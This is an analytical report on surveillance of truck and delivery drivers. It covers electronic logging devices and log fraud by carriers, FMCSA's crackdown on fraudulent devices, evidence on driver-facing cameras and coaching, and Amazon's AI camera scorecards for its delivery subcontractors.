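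Levy was surprised by how often companies tolerated or encouraged such resistance. They wanted to comply with federal rules but also to keep freight moving. The reviewer describes managers who edited entries afterwards or urged drivers to record work trips under an exemption meant for personal ones. The load arrived on time, but a later audit could still find the violation.

Levy therefore doubts that beating the device is always a victory for the driver. She calls some cases "self-exploitation", because a driver who hides two hours of driving gains two more hours of work in a trade that pays badly. The reviewer replies that drivers also do it to get home for a weekend, or on principle. Both motives are plausible, but when drivers do it to finish a job, the customer who kept the truck waiting pays nothing for the delay.

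Drivers who quit escape the monitoring but don't change the system. Levy argues that their leaving also makes the roads less safe, because the veterans who resent the devices most tend to have the best safety records, and beginners replace them. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. A House resolution in late 2018 would have asked a committee to study how many drivers had left because of the mandate, but it expired when that Congress ended.

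Organised opposition had mixed results. The lawsuit that overturned the 2010 rule forced FMCSA to write protections against harassment. In a second lawsuit, in 2016, opponents argued that a recorder in a cab where someone lives for weeks is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this because trucking is a "pervasively regulated" industry, which the government has more freedom to inspect. The Black Smoke Matters protests against trucking regulation in 2019 left the mandate in place. Drivers gained more from the listening sessions that FMCSA held after the mandate, since the agency loosened the hours rules in September 2020, which eased the pressure on drivers who used the device honestly.

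None of this grew into a lasting movement. Long-haul drivers work alone and far apart, and Levy met none who seemed excited about collective action.

### Falsified logs after the mandate

Drivers filled in paper logs themselves, but electronic logs are stored on a company's or supplier's computers, where other people can reach them. The law left it to manufacturers to certify that their own devices meet the federal requirements. In *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025), trucking consultant Brandon Wiseman notes that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had not historically tested the devices or inspected their software before listing them. NMFTA, a freight association, reported that outside security researchers had found devices without encrypted communications. The researchers also found that FMCSA's test plan still contained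 the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here."

A 2022 crash between a truck and a bus showed how a company could exploit these weaknesses. The truck's log listed two drivers, which is legal and keeps a truck moving longer because each driver has a separate limit on hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, found no evidence of a second person. The carrier, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for drivers who did not exist. Its driver, who was fatigued at the time of the crash, told investigators that the company's instructions were to call when the hours ran out so its staff could sign in someone else. FMCSA then reviewed the company and found other cases like this one.

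In 2025 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets the standards for roadside inspections, found suppliers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) altering logs themselves. Jeremy Disbrow, its inspection specialist, said that tampered logs usually look perfect and that suppliers often change the shipping papers to match. Inspectors check the log against those papers, so the check fails if one party controls both.

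FMCSA announced an overhaul of its vetting of electronic logging devices in December 2025. Staff now verify a supplier's contact details, technical specifications and device images, and compare each application with earlier ones, including those for revoked devices. They then approve the application, deny it, ask for more information or review it further. The comparison addresses a weakness that had let suppliers return under a new name. One fleet owner, Zach Meiborg, claimed that some copied their code and started another company within a week. But suppliers still certify their own devices, and the agency does not test them in a laboratory or on the road.

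Since 1 April 2026, inspectors have been able to put a driver out of service, meaning order the driver to stop, for tampering with an electronic log. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) explains that the test is whether the inspector can work out roughly when the driver really drove and rested. If a receipt shows that a recorded break was false, the inspector may still be able to work out the true times and can treat the entry as an ordinary false log. If someone has rewritten the record so thoroughly that the inspector can't tell when the driver last rested, it counts as tampering, and the driver may have to stop for 10 hours.

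FMCSA has also been removing devices from its approved list much faster than before. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (FreightWaves, 2026). On 12 November 2026 it removed another 133, including 12 that suppliers had withdrawn. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency alleged some suppliers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road, and others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. The agency also alleged that some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, a speed at which 20 hours of driving at 65 would appear as 10.

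These totals count products, not the trucks that used them or the drivers who cheated. Some devices came off the list for technical failings, and the agency reinstated one of the 133 within about a week, as FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reports. A company may also sell one product under several names. In Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research*, NMFTA researcher Ohr argues that if a device is sold under 50 labels and one allows cheating, the agency should revoke all 50.

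Carriers, inspectors and drivers now mostly agree that electronic logs need tighter control. In November 2026 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents carriers, published a plan for independent certification on the Canadian model. The plan, quoted in Lockridge (2026), *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, cites a CVSA analysis that found a 56 percent higher rate of reportable crashes among fleets with tampering violations. That does not prove tampering caused the crashes, because a company that forges logs may also neglect its brakes. Even the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which fought the mandate in court, backed the November removals of logging devices, according to Guthrie (2026), in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*. Members who keep honest logs have to compete for loads with fleets that can erase a day's driving.

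### Who wants the record changed

Drivers who are paid by the mile have a reason to hide hours, and some do it without being asked. Owner-operators choose their own devices, so a dishonest log in their trucks is usually their own decision. In the recent fraud cases, though, the carrier or its supplier could change the record and often had a stronger motive than the driver, because a few extra hours bring one driver some additional miles, while a fleet that gains those hours on each of 200 trucks can underbid its competitors every day.

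How freely the drivers took part is harder to determine. Triton's driver could have refused to make the call, at some risk to the job. Overdrive also cites court documents in which drivers allege that a Chicago-area fleet ran a large cheating network, which suggests that some drivers working under falsified logs object to them. Danielle Chaffin of Revenova, which supplies transport management software, warned that dispatchers with access to the stored data can push drivers past legal limits and still show a clean record.

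The penalties do not follow this division of responsibility. An out-of-service order stops the driver, who earns nothing while parked, even if someone in an office made the change. When the agency revokes a device, the carrier has 60 days to replace it. Drivers may return to paper logs during that time, but those still using the revoked device afterward risk being ordered off the road.

### The device as protection, and the ban on harassment

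Levy's finding that companies encourage drivers to break the rules is also the best argument for electronic logs. A driver with a paper log who refused to go on after 11 hours had to defend a personal choice, because both sides knew the logbook could hide the extra driving. An accurate electronic log gives the same driver a reason to stop that the dispatcher cannot argue with. In 2014, FMCSA estimated that the extra trucks and drivers needed to legally do the work drivers were doing beyond the limits would cost $604 million a year.

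This protection depends on the employer being unable to change the log. Triton's driver had an electronic device and a legal limit, but neither protected him because the company could sign in a driver who did not exist. Stricter certification therefore protects employees, even though the logs can also be used against them. Levy told FreightWaves that she doesn't think of her argument as an objection to the mandate as such. She would start by changing how truckers are paid. They are exempt from the federal law that guarantees overtime, and if they earned money for waiting and loading, they would have less reason to drive tired or to hide it. Her claim that the devices made crashes more common is stronger than the crash data support.

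Carriers can also use the electronic log to pressure drivers. To meet the court's objection, FMCSA's 2015 rule explicitly banned harassment, which it defined as using information from the device in a way that the carrier knew, or should have known, would make the driver break the hours limits or drive while ill or tired. The rule also added a complaint procedure and heavier penalties, and it gave drivers access to their own records, some control over edits, and a way to mute the device while resting.

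That definition is narrow. A company that repeatedly wakes a driver has not clearly broken the ban if the driver stays parked. If the driver gives in and sets off exhausted, the driver has to show that the company should have known, while the company can point to a log with several legal hours left. The ban works best when a dispatcher orders someone to keep driving past the eleventh hour, a violation that an accurate log already shows.

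There is hardly any public evidence on how often drivers have complained under the procedure or how often FMCSA has upheld a complaint. Even a small number of complaints would be hard to interpret, because drivers who complain have to accuse the company that assigns their next load. In a trade with high turnover, it is often easier to find another employer.

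## Driver-facing cameras with and without coaching

Unlike an ELD, which records when a truck moves, a driver-facing camera can show whether the driver is wearing a seat belt, holding a phone or nodding off. Older models save a short video clip when a sensor detects a hard brake or a swerve. Newer ones, such as those in Amazon's delivery vans, also run software that recognises a phone or an unfastened belt and warns the driver immediately. A supervisor may then watch the clip with the driver, use it as grounds for discipline, or never open it.

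The best evidence on which of these steps changes how people drive comes from a NIOSH trial that began in 2012, before AI cameras became common.

### The NIOSH trial

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports on a trial of 315 vehicles and 625 drivers at 20 sites in 12 states, which ran from April 2012 to July 2014. The 152 delivery trucks that CDC fitted with event recorders took refrigerated goods to convenience stores. The other 163 vehicles were pickups that technicians drove to oil and gas sites.

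Each vehicle carried one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. When the device detected a sudden manoeuvre, it saved video from 15 seconds before to 15 seconds after. Observers at the camera supplier checked each clip for about 60 behaviours, from eating to driving the wrong way, and scored it from 0 to 4. Bell and colleagues counted a clip as risky if it scored 3 or 4. A clip could score that high for one serious act, such as texting, or for several lesser ones together, such as mild speeding without a seat belt.

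The trial had four periods. In the first, no driver got individual feedback, which gave the researchers a baseline. In the second, some sites got warning lights and others got lights plus coaching, and in the third they swapped. Control sites got neither lights nor coaching. In the fourth, all individual feedback stopped. The researchers assigned sites to groups at random at the oil and gas company but not at the trucking company.

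The lights sat in a small box near the mirror. They stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors received no summary of them. In coaching sessions, a supervisor and a driver watched the driver's clips in private. The supplier trained supervisors to act like a sports coach "going over game films" with an athlete. Each week, supervisors aimed to meet every driver who had a serious clip. They logged at least one session for 258 of the 292 drivers who had such clips during the coaching period, though one site reached only 52 percent.

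The table gives the share of clips that were risky. The control sites' 9.8 percent is for both feedback periods combined, and the lights-only figure comes from sites that had not yet had coaching.

| Period | Sites with feedback | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Warning lights only | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Lights plus coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback stopped | 4.8% | 10.6% |

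Bell and colleagues compared the groups by odds ratios. The odds of a risky clip are the number of risky clips divided by the number of other clips. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. After allowing for each group's baseline, the odds with coaching plus lights were 0.52 times those at the control sites, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.82. They were 0.61 times the odds with lights alone. Lights alone did not differ reliably from the control sites. The odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.43, which includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

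The benefit of coaching looks smaller in the raw counts than in the published model. During coaching, the odds fell to 54 percent of their starting level at the sites with feedback and to 76 percent at the control sites, a ratio of about 0.7. The model estimates each group and period separately, so its result need not match the pooled totals, and 0.7 lies inside its confidence interval. Coaching very probably helped, but the true reduction may be nearer 30 percent than 50.

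The weak result for lights makes sense because they responded to braking and swerving but not to phone use or unfastened seat belts, which made up a large part of the risk scores. Bell and colleagues suggest that lights might show a stronger effect if researchers counted only harsh manoeuvres.

Unfastened seat belts were the most common problem, making up 41 percent of the behaviours that observers coded. During coaching, the share of clips with an unfastened belt fell from 21 to 14 percent. At the control sites it rose from 31 to 40 percent, then dropped to 25 percent in the last period, though nobody there was coached. Driving evidently varied a lot for reasons the trial did not capture, and there were only five control sites to average out these swings.

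The trial cannot show whether coaching prevented crashes, because the supplier did not score collisions, out of concern about legal liability, and the researchers left them out. The researchers also did not know what supervisors said in the sessions, or whether the companies rewarded good driving or punished bad driving. Some drivers may have learned from the videos, and others may simply have realised that their boss was now watching.

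### Driving softer

The camera supplier knew from experience that drivers learn to "drive softer". They brake and turn more gently, so the camera triggers less often, but they may still use their phones at the wheel. A fleet that counts clips of phone use will then overstate its progress.

Suppose that drivers in a hypothetical fleet use a phone on 1,000 trips in one month and the camera triggers on 10 percent of them, producing 100 clips of phone use. Some months later, drivers use a phone on 800 trips, but they drive more gently, so the camera triggers on only 5 percent of those trips and produces 40 clips. The number of clips has fallen by 60 percent, while phone use has fallen by 20 percent.

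The supplier usually corrects for this by making the trigger more sensitive from time to time, so that clips keep coming in at a steady rate. In the example, bringing the trigger rate back to 10 percent would produce 80 clips, and the count would correctly fall by 20 percent. But this works only if the adjustment is exactly right, and the firm that makes it also sells the product.

Bell and colleagues therefore asked for a separate set of clips from a trigger that stayed the same throughout the study. They made it sensitive enough that a medium-duty truck would set it off by braking at 0.236 g, which means slowing from 60 to 40 miles per hour in just under four seconds. The supplier randomly selected one of these clips per vehicle per day, and the researchers analysed the share that were risky rather than the number of clips.

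The share of clips that show phone use is much harder to distort than the number. Suppose the invented fleet makes 10,000 trips each month, and gentler driving halves the trigger rate on all of them. Total clips fall from 1,000 to 500, and clips of phone use fall from 100 to 40. The share showing a phone falls from 10 to 8 percent, a drop of one fifth, which matches the real fall in phone use. The method would still mislead if drivers were gentler only while holding the phone.

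The researchers also had to discard 16 percent of the clips because something blocked the view or the camera was out of line. They attribute the problem to misaligned cameras and acknowledge that discarding the clips may have biased the results. If drivers with something to hide blocked their cameras more often, the remaining clips would make drivers' behavior look better than it was.

Simpler sensors are easier to fool than cameras, which can show whether someone is actually wearing a seat belt. Bell and colleagues mention an earlier study of ambulance crews that used a sensor to register whether the belt was fastened. The researchers admitted that some crew members may have triggered the sensor without wearing the belt.

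### What happened when the feedback stopped

In the last period of the NIOSH trial, which NIOSH says lasted about three months, supervisors stopped coaching and the feedback lights were turned off. Risky clips fell further, to 4.8 percent, against 10.6 percent at the control sites, but the gain in seat-belt use did not reliably outlast the coaching. Hospital staff, by contrast, became less careful about washing their hands once electronic monitoring ended. The truck cameras kept recording throughout, so the trial did not test what happens when surveillance ends.

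Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found a similar pattern in seven fleets with 116 vehicles and 354 drivers. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), they recorded normal driving for one month, added monitoring and coaching for nine months, then withdrew the programme and observed for two more. Serious safety events fell by 64 percent in one fleet and 37 percent in another during the nine months. In the two months after withdrawal, the reductions were 73 and 69 percent, evidently measured against the first month. Coaching was more effective when it came within a week of the event and less effective when it was sporadic.

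The baseline for these results was a single month, so if that month was unusually bad in either fleet, later months would look better whatever the supervisors did. The article gives figures for only two of the seven fleets. It also mentions no control group, so driver departures and changes in season or route could all have contributed to the improvement.

The fleets drove 3.8 million miles in total. Virginia Tech's earlier study of electronic recorders found about 5.3 crashes of all kinds per million miles. At that rate, the fleets would have had around 20 crashes in the whole year and perhaps two in the baseline month, far too few to show a change in crashes.

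### A baseline the drivers did not know about

Every driver in the NIOSH trial knew about the camera, so they may have driven more carefully than usual even during the baseline period. Another Virginia Tech team avoided this problem in a study of crews who service oil and gas wells in Colorado and Utah. According to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020), a vendor plugged recorders into the crews' pickups without telling them, and the researchers got usable baseline data from 21 vehicles. The devices recorded speeding, hard braking and sudden changes of direction, but they were not cameras.

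Four employees then agreed to take part in the rest of the study, and for six weeks they received weekly scores, reports of specific incidents and coaching. Speeding events fell from 3.6–8.7 an hour, when drivers were unaware of the devices, to 1.49–3.61. Aggressive manoeuvres fell from 0.89–1.18 an hour to 0.41–0.59. According to the published summary, speeding fell by 60 percent and aggressive driving by 50 percent.

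The hidden baseline is a strength because it shows how people drove when they had no reason to perform. But there were only four volunteers, and employees who volunteer for coaching are probably more willing to change than those who refuse. There was no control group, and six weeks is short enough that the whole effect could be reactivity. Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, concluded that monitoring needs "some sort of accountability" to change behaviour, which agrees with the NIOSH result.

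The recorders also showed that technicians drove an average of 147.5 miles to reach a well, which added almost three hours to a working day of 12.5 hours. The federal limits on truckers' hours do not cover these workers. A supervisor can coach a technician to brake more gently, but coaching cannot shorten the working day, because the employer sets its length.

### The crash reductions that vendors claim

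Camera companies report reductions about as large as the biggest in these studies, and they report them for crashes as well as risky driving. *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* (Menzies) describes an analysis by Samsara, one of the largest suppliers, of 2,600 fleets among its own customers. Fleets that used cameras facing both ways, in-cab alerts and coaching had 73 percent fewer crashes after 30 months, more than twice the reduction in fleets with only road-facing cameras. In larger fleets, phone use fell by 96 percent.

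The cameras probably did not cause all of this. In the same report, the customers' federal safety scores also improved over the 30 months, by 83 percent for drugs and alcohol and by 57 percent for compliance with the working-hours rules. A dashboard camera should have little influence on either. Like the fleets that bought electronic logs early, many of these customers were probably improving their safety in other ways at the same time. Companies also tend to buy safety equipment after a bad year, and the next year would usually be better anyway. Without a comparison to similar fleets that did not buy cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of the 73 percent the cameras caused.

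In *Op-ed*, an opinion piece in FreightWaves, Motive says that the camera it launched in 2021 has prevented more than 170,000 accidents and saved an estimated 1,500 lives, or about 300 lives a year over roughly five years. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, reports a 2017 estimate by the AAA Foundation, a road-safety charity, that video monitoring would prevent 293 deaths a year if every large truck in the United States had it. Motive has only a share of that market, so its claim looks too high, even allowing for customers who drive other vehicles.

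Forecasts differ widely, partly because researchers have few crash results to start from. Wendt also cites vendor-sponsored work from Virginia Tech that estimated monitoring could prevent 801 deaths a year, nearly three times the AAA figure, although that total includes buses. Virginia Tech offers fleets a calculator in which video monitoring prevents 20 to 52.2 percent of truck crashes that involve driver error. The upper figure is the same as the fall in risky driving events that Virginia Tech researchers found at one carrier in 2011, in a four-month study with no control group. If the figure comes from that study, the calculator treats a fall in risky events as an equal fall in crashes.

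### Who paid for the comparison of three cameras

Virginia Tech also ran a widely advertised comparison of AI cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx. The tests took place in spring 2023, though the university's catalogue gives the date of the report's latest revision, October 2025. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) states that Motive paid for the work and chose the six behaviours tested.

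The researchers mounted all three cameras in one truck on a closed track. One driver performed each behaviour 39 times in daylight, twilight and darkness, and the researchers noted whether each camera gave an alert in the cab.

| Behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone raised | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
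| Following too closely | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | alert switched off |
| No seat belt | 100% | alert not enabled | 100% |

Motive told customers that its camera had caught unsafe driving 86 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for Samsara's. The researchers learned only after the study that nobody had properly enabled Samsara's seat-belt alert. On the four behaviours for which all three cameras produced alerts, Motive's camera is still well ahead, with a simple average of 77 percent against 30 for Samsara's and 21 for Lytx's.

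Samsara took legal action over the dispute, and in February 2026 an arbitrator awarded it $30.3 million, partly over how Motive had advertised this study and another, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). The decision is sealed, so the reasoning is not public. Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, now carries a notice that the arbitrator ruled its claim of being three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy "literally false".

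Even a perfect score would not have shown that a camera makes driving safer. Camden and colleagues did not examine false alerts in depth, and a camera that alerted constantly would have scored perfectly. They also stress that an alert does not mean the driver changed their behavior, and that they did not assess safety benefits. A later Virginia Tech test of a Nauto camera, *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), likewise measured alerts for tasks the sponsor had selected.

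These figures show that alert counts can change even when drivers' behavior does not. Lytx's camera caught phone calls in 73 percent of the daytime runs and in none at twilight or at night. A fleet with such a camera would record fewer calls in winter, when more driving is done in the dark, even if its drivers phoned just as much. All three companies have probably improved their software since 2023, and improved software produces more alerts from the same driving.

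### What drivers think of the cameras

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's non-profit research body, surveyed 2,100 drivers about cameras. The 650 who had a driver-facing camera at the time gave it an average approval of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10 (ATRI, 2023). Road-facing cameras scored 8.19 among their users, according to TTNews' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (2023). Drivers evidently object to being filmed in a cab where many of them also sleep, rather than to video itself.

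Women rated the protection of their privacy 34 percent lower than men did. Wendt reports that some described voyeurism, comments on their looks and sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed the footage. Other drivers said that managers had discussed off-duty footage of them. One driver felt that the camera made the job more dangerous because being watched was stressful, even with nothing to hide.

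Leslie (2024), in *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras*, showed that approval of the cameras was 87 percent higher where carriers used the footage for coaching, training and improving their safety programmes than where they did none of these. Approval was also 22 percent higher for cameras that save clips only after an event than for those that record continuously. These gains start from a very low base. If approval were 2 out of 10 where carriers did none of these things, an 87 percent rise would bring it to about 3.7.

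Alex Leslie of ATRI said in CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras* that drivers with a camera rate it more than twice as high as drivers without that experience do. Some drivers may get used to a camera and find it less bad than they feared. But drivers who hate the idea can take a job at a company without cameras, and the remaining users will then look more content even if nobody has changed their mind.

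Drivers who were asked what would make the cameras acceptable mostly wanted limits on who could use the footage and when. Nearly 19 percent wanted the company to view it only after a crash, and almost 17 percent wanted the camera off when the truck was parked or the driver was off duty. About 7 percent asked for more pay, and a similar share asked for an end to punishment. Most drivers accepted that safety directors should see the footage. Drivers were least willing to let dispatchers and executives see it, which fits Levy's account of dispatchers who used data to argue with drivers.

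The most popular request, that supervisors open footage only after a crash, conflicts with the best evidence. It would prevent them from coaching drivers beforehand, and coaching is the part of the NIOSH programme that worked. Some of the other requests would not interfere with coaching. Turning the camera off while the driver sleeps loses no footage that a coach would need, and a promise not to punish behaviour that led to no incident may make drivers more willing to listen.

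### Footage as a defence and as evidence against the driver

Carriers often tell drivers that the camera will protect them, and sometimes it does. Legal and insurance experts surveyed by ATRI estimated that driver-facing footage, when available, clears the driver in 52 percent of insurance claims and 49 percent of court cases. These figures are the experts' impressions, not counts of cases. They estimated that road-facing footage clears drivers more often, 63 percent of the time, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Driver-Facing Cameras Can Help or Hinder Legal Cases and Insurance Claims*.

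One driver gave ATRI an example of how road-facing and driver-facing cameras differ. Someone runs a red light and hits a truck. The road-facing camera proves that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the trucker taking a drink at that moment, which the other side's lawyer can use in court. Lawyers for the injured party can also demand older footage and use it to argue that the driver had a history of carelessness. This is one reason legal experts, like drivers, prefer cameras that save only footage of events. Still, drivers whose side had used driver-facing footage in a lawsuit thought better of the cameras than other drivers did.

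Since 2024, FMCSA has accepted video from trucking companies asking it to remove non-preventable crashes from their federal safety scores, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* (2026). This gives companies another reason to film, though a road-facing camera would often be enough.

Coaching also leaves a record. Legal experts told ATRI that poor coaching can be worse for a carrier than none, because a jury may see repeated sessions about the same bad habit as proof that the company knew about the problem and failed to act. A carrier with good legal advice therefore has a reason either to coach properly or to take the cheaper option of not opening the clips.

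### How managers use the clips

Trials measure whether coaching works on average, but not what goes wrong in an ordinary fleet. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 managers and followed up with some drivers for a University of Arkansas study, *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* Managers valued video because it ended arguments about what had happened. A supervisor and a driver who watch the same clip can discuss what to do next time, whereas a record of a hard brake alone can lead to a dispute over whether another car cut in.

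The interviews also revealed three ways the technology can fail. Drivers avoid systems they find intrusive or out of touch with real road conditions. Some come to rely on the warnings and pay less attention themselves. When alerts are constant, drivers stop noticing them and may miss an important one. Benchmarks that reward cameras for alerting as often as possible encourage suppliers to build systems with this last problem.

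Twenty-five managers are too few to show how common any of this is, and managers may view their own coaching more favourably than drivers do. Lockridge (2026), in *Driver Trust Can Make or Break the Success of Fleet Safety Technology*, reports similar findings from Teletrac Navman, whose research suggests that drivers respond better when companies introduce the system properly, are open about the data and give praise as well as criticism. Teletrac Navman sells such systems, so it has an interest in blaming poor results on the way customers use them.

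### The missing crash data

In June 2026 ATRI began studying whether driver-facing cameras reduce crashes, which the trials leave open. It asked carriers to send in their data by 24 July (ATRI, 2026). In late November, its publication list showed no results from the study.

ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects data from carriers that have cameras in practically all their trucks, covering one year before they began installing the cameras and one year with them fully in place. Carriers report miles driven, recordable crashes by severity, violations and alerts. They also report which other safety equipment they fitted and when, and whether they use footage for coaching or for discipline. With enough carriers, ATRI could check whether crashes fell more where supervisors coached, and whether falling alerts went along with falling crashes.

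Carriers choose whether to take part, which was also a weakness of the early studies of electronic logs. A safety manager whose fleet had fewer crashes after the cameras went in has more reason to fill in a long form than one whose fleet did not. ATRI plans a separate survey of carriers without cameras, and those carriers could serve as a comparison group if the survey collects the same crash figures for the same years. Carriers that installed cameras and later removed them may fit neither survey.

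## AI cameras and scorecards in Amazon delivery vans

In the camera trials, the drivers' employer also decided what to do with their clips. Amazon divides these roles between itself and small subcontractors, which it calls delivery service partners. The subcontractors hire and pay the drivers, who wear Amazon uniforms and drive Amazon-branded vans, while Amazon sets the routes and delivery standards, requires the cameras and rates the results.

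Amazon counts over 4,400 subcontractor owners and 390,000 driving jobs since its delivery subcontracting programme began in 2018. Schneider, Weil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Amazon Drives Low Wages* that the arrangement gives Amazon tight control over delivery without an employer's legal duties. In *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, Eidelson (2026) uses thousands of pages of company records that Bloomberg Businessweek obtained from the US government to describe "intimate and intensive regulation" of drivers whom Amazon insists it does not employ. Amazon can also end a subcontractor's contract unilaterally, according to the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer. Subcontractors get all their delivery work from Amazon, so those that lose the contract usually close.

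### From a camera event to a subcontractor's income

In February 2021 Amazon announced that it would put cameras from the start-up Netradyne in its branded vans. Four lenses cover the road, the driver and both sides of the vehicle, according to an article republished by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2021). An Amazon safety manager, quoted by the reporter Asher-Schapiro, said the cameras record all the time but do not stream live. When the software detects an event, such as a missed stop sign, the camera uploads the footage for Amazon and the subcontractor to see. A robotic voice sometimes warns the driver as well.

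Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) gave the scoring rules from internal Amazon documents. The table shows what a subcontractor needed that year for the top rating, "fantastic". Amazon may have changed the limits since.

| Measure | What counted as an event | Limit for the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | 0.6 seconds or less behind another vehicle | about 5 per 100 trips |
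| Distraction | looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | under 5 per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | no full stop at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn or a red light, which counted as 10 events | 50 per 100 trips |

Every week Amazon rated each driver from "fantastic" to "poor" and combined the scores into a scorecard for the subcontractor. Safety and compliance made up 40 percent of that scorecard. The owner of one delivery company said Amazon paid 15 cents more per package to fleets with the top rating, which would be $3,000 a week for a company delivering 20,000 packages a week. An owner in Washington state said a delivery company could not survive without the bonus.

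Owners passed this pressure on to drivers. After watching about 12 clips of someone without a seat belt, one owner texted the whole team that anybody with a single camera event would automatically lose their incentive pay. Amazon's limits left the company some room for error, but under this owner's rule a driver would lose the pay over one event, even if the software had flagged it by mistake.

### Amazon's pilot figures

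Amazon's main evidence for the cameras is a pilot that ran from April to October 2020 and covered over two million miles of delivery routes. In a statement quoted by FreightWaves, the company said accidents fell by 48 percent, stop sign violations by 20 percent, driving without a seat belt by 60 percent and distracted driving by 45 percent.

In September 2021 an Amazon spokesperson gave Vice new figures, said to cover the whole period since the pilot began. They showed sign and signal violations down 77 percent and distracted driving down 75 percent, but the figures for accidents and seat belts were unchanged at 48 and 60 percent. By then more than half the national fleet had cameras, so Amazon may have repeated the pilot results for those two. Amazon also used the 48 percent figure when it introduced the cameras in Britain.

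The statement leaves out the number of accidents, the period Amazon compared the pilot with, and any comparison with similar vans that had no cameras. The number affects how likely it is that the fall was due to chance. At the crash rate Virginia Tech found for large trucks, two million miles would normally produce about 11 crashes, and a fall to 6 could easily be luck. Delivery vans that stop all day on residential streets probably have many more minor collisions. If 100 accidents were expected, a fall to 52 would be very unlikely to be chance.

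The pandemic sharply reduced traffic on American roads in the spring of 2020, so if Amazon compared the pilot with 2019, accidents would probably have fallen without any cameras. Amazon could hardly have counted missed stop signs before it installed the cameras, so its baseline for violations was presumably a period in which the cameras recorded but gave no warnings. The company did not describe such a period.

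The Next Web (2021) went slightly too far in concluding that there was no evidence the system makes drivers safer. The NIOSH trial found that coaching based on camera clips reduces risky driving, and Amazon's subcontractors had a strong financial reason to act on the clips. But the 48 percent figure cannot show how many accidents the cameras prevented.

### Wrong flags and appeals

Vice interviewed one subcontractor and six drivers in five states. Drivers said the system recorded events when another car cut in ahead of them or when they checked a side mirror. The following-distance rule makes the first complaint plausible. At 30 miles per hour, a van travels about 26 feet in 0.6 seconds, so a car that cuts in 20 feet ahead meets the definition of an event whatever the van driver does. One driver said the software mistook yield signs for stop signs and had flagged a missed stop on a dirt road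 with no sign. In *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023), another driver complained of having to pull over for a sip of coffee.

Accounts from seven people with grievances cannot show how often the software is wrong, and neither Amazon nor Netradyne appears to have published an error rate for the vans. Even a low rate could matter, because a van that passes 40 stop signs per trip would pass 4,000 in 100 trips. If the software wrongly flagged one proper stop in 100, those errors alone would produce 40 events, most of the limit of 50.

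Subcontractors can dispute events through an online portal, and Amazon told Vice that its employees manually review every appeal so that errors do not affect drivers or their companies. But four drivers and an owner in Washington said that appealing was impossible in most cases. The owner said there were too many events to review and too little chance of overturning one. A driver in Oklahoma could not get the subcontractor to take up a complaint without clear evidence.

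Both accounts could be true. Amazon may examine every appeal carefully, but most wrong flags may never be appealed because the driver has to persuade an employer who has little time and may see little to gain from appealing. As in Motive's system, an event counts unless someone with the right access objects to it.

More recent accounts come from interviews by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group led by the former Google ethicist Timnit Gebru. Wilkins relates several of them, with names changed, in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*. A driver called Johnny said that the seat-belt sensors failed across a subcontractor's vans. The subcontractor reported the fault to Amazon, but the system still recorded seven violations against Johnny, who lost the job a few days later. The lead researcher, Adrienne Williams, is a former Amazon driver,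 which probably helped drivers to speak openly but also gives Williams a personal stake.

### Stopping twice at a stop sign

At some intersections a bush or a parked car blocks the view from the stop sign, and the driver has to roll forward to see whether anything is coming. Several drivers told Vice that they had begun stopping twice, once at the sign because of the camera and again where they could see.

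Traffic law generally requires drivers to stop at the sign, so Amazon was not asking for anything improper. But at a blind intersection, the second stop, where the driver can see the road, is the one that prevents a collision. The scorecard records a violation for skipping the first stop but not the second, so a driver under time pressure who skips one of them has a financial reason to skip the second. The violation rate can then fall through gaming while the risk of a crash stays the same or rises.

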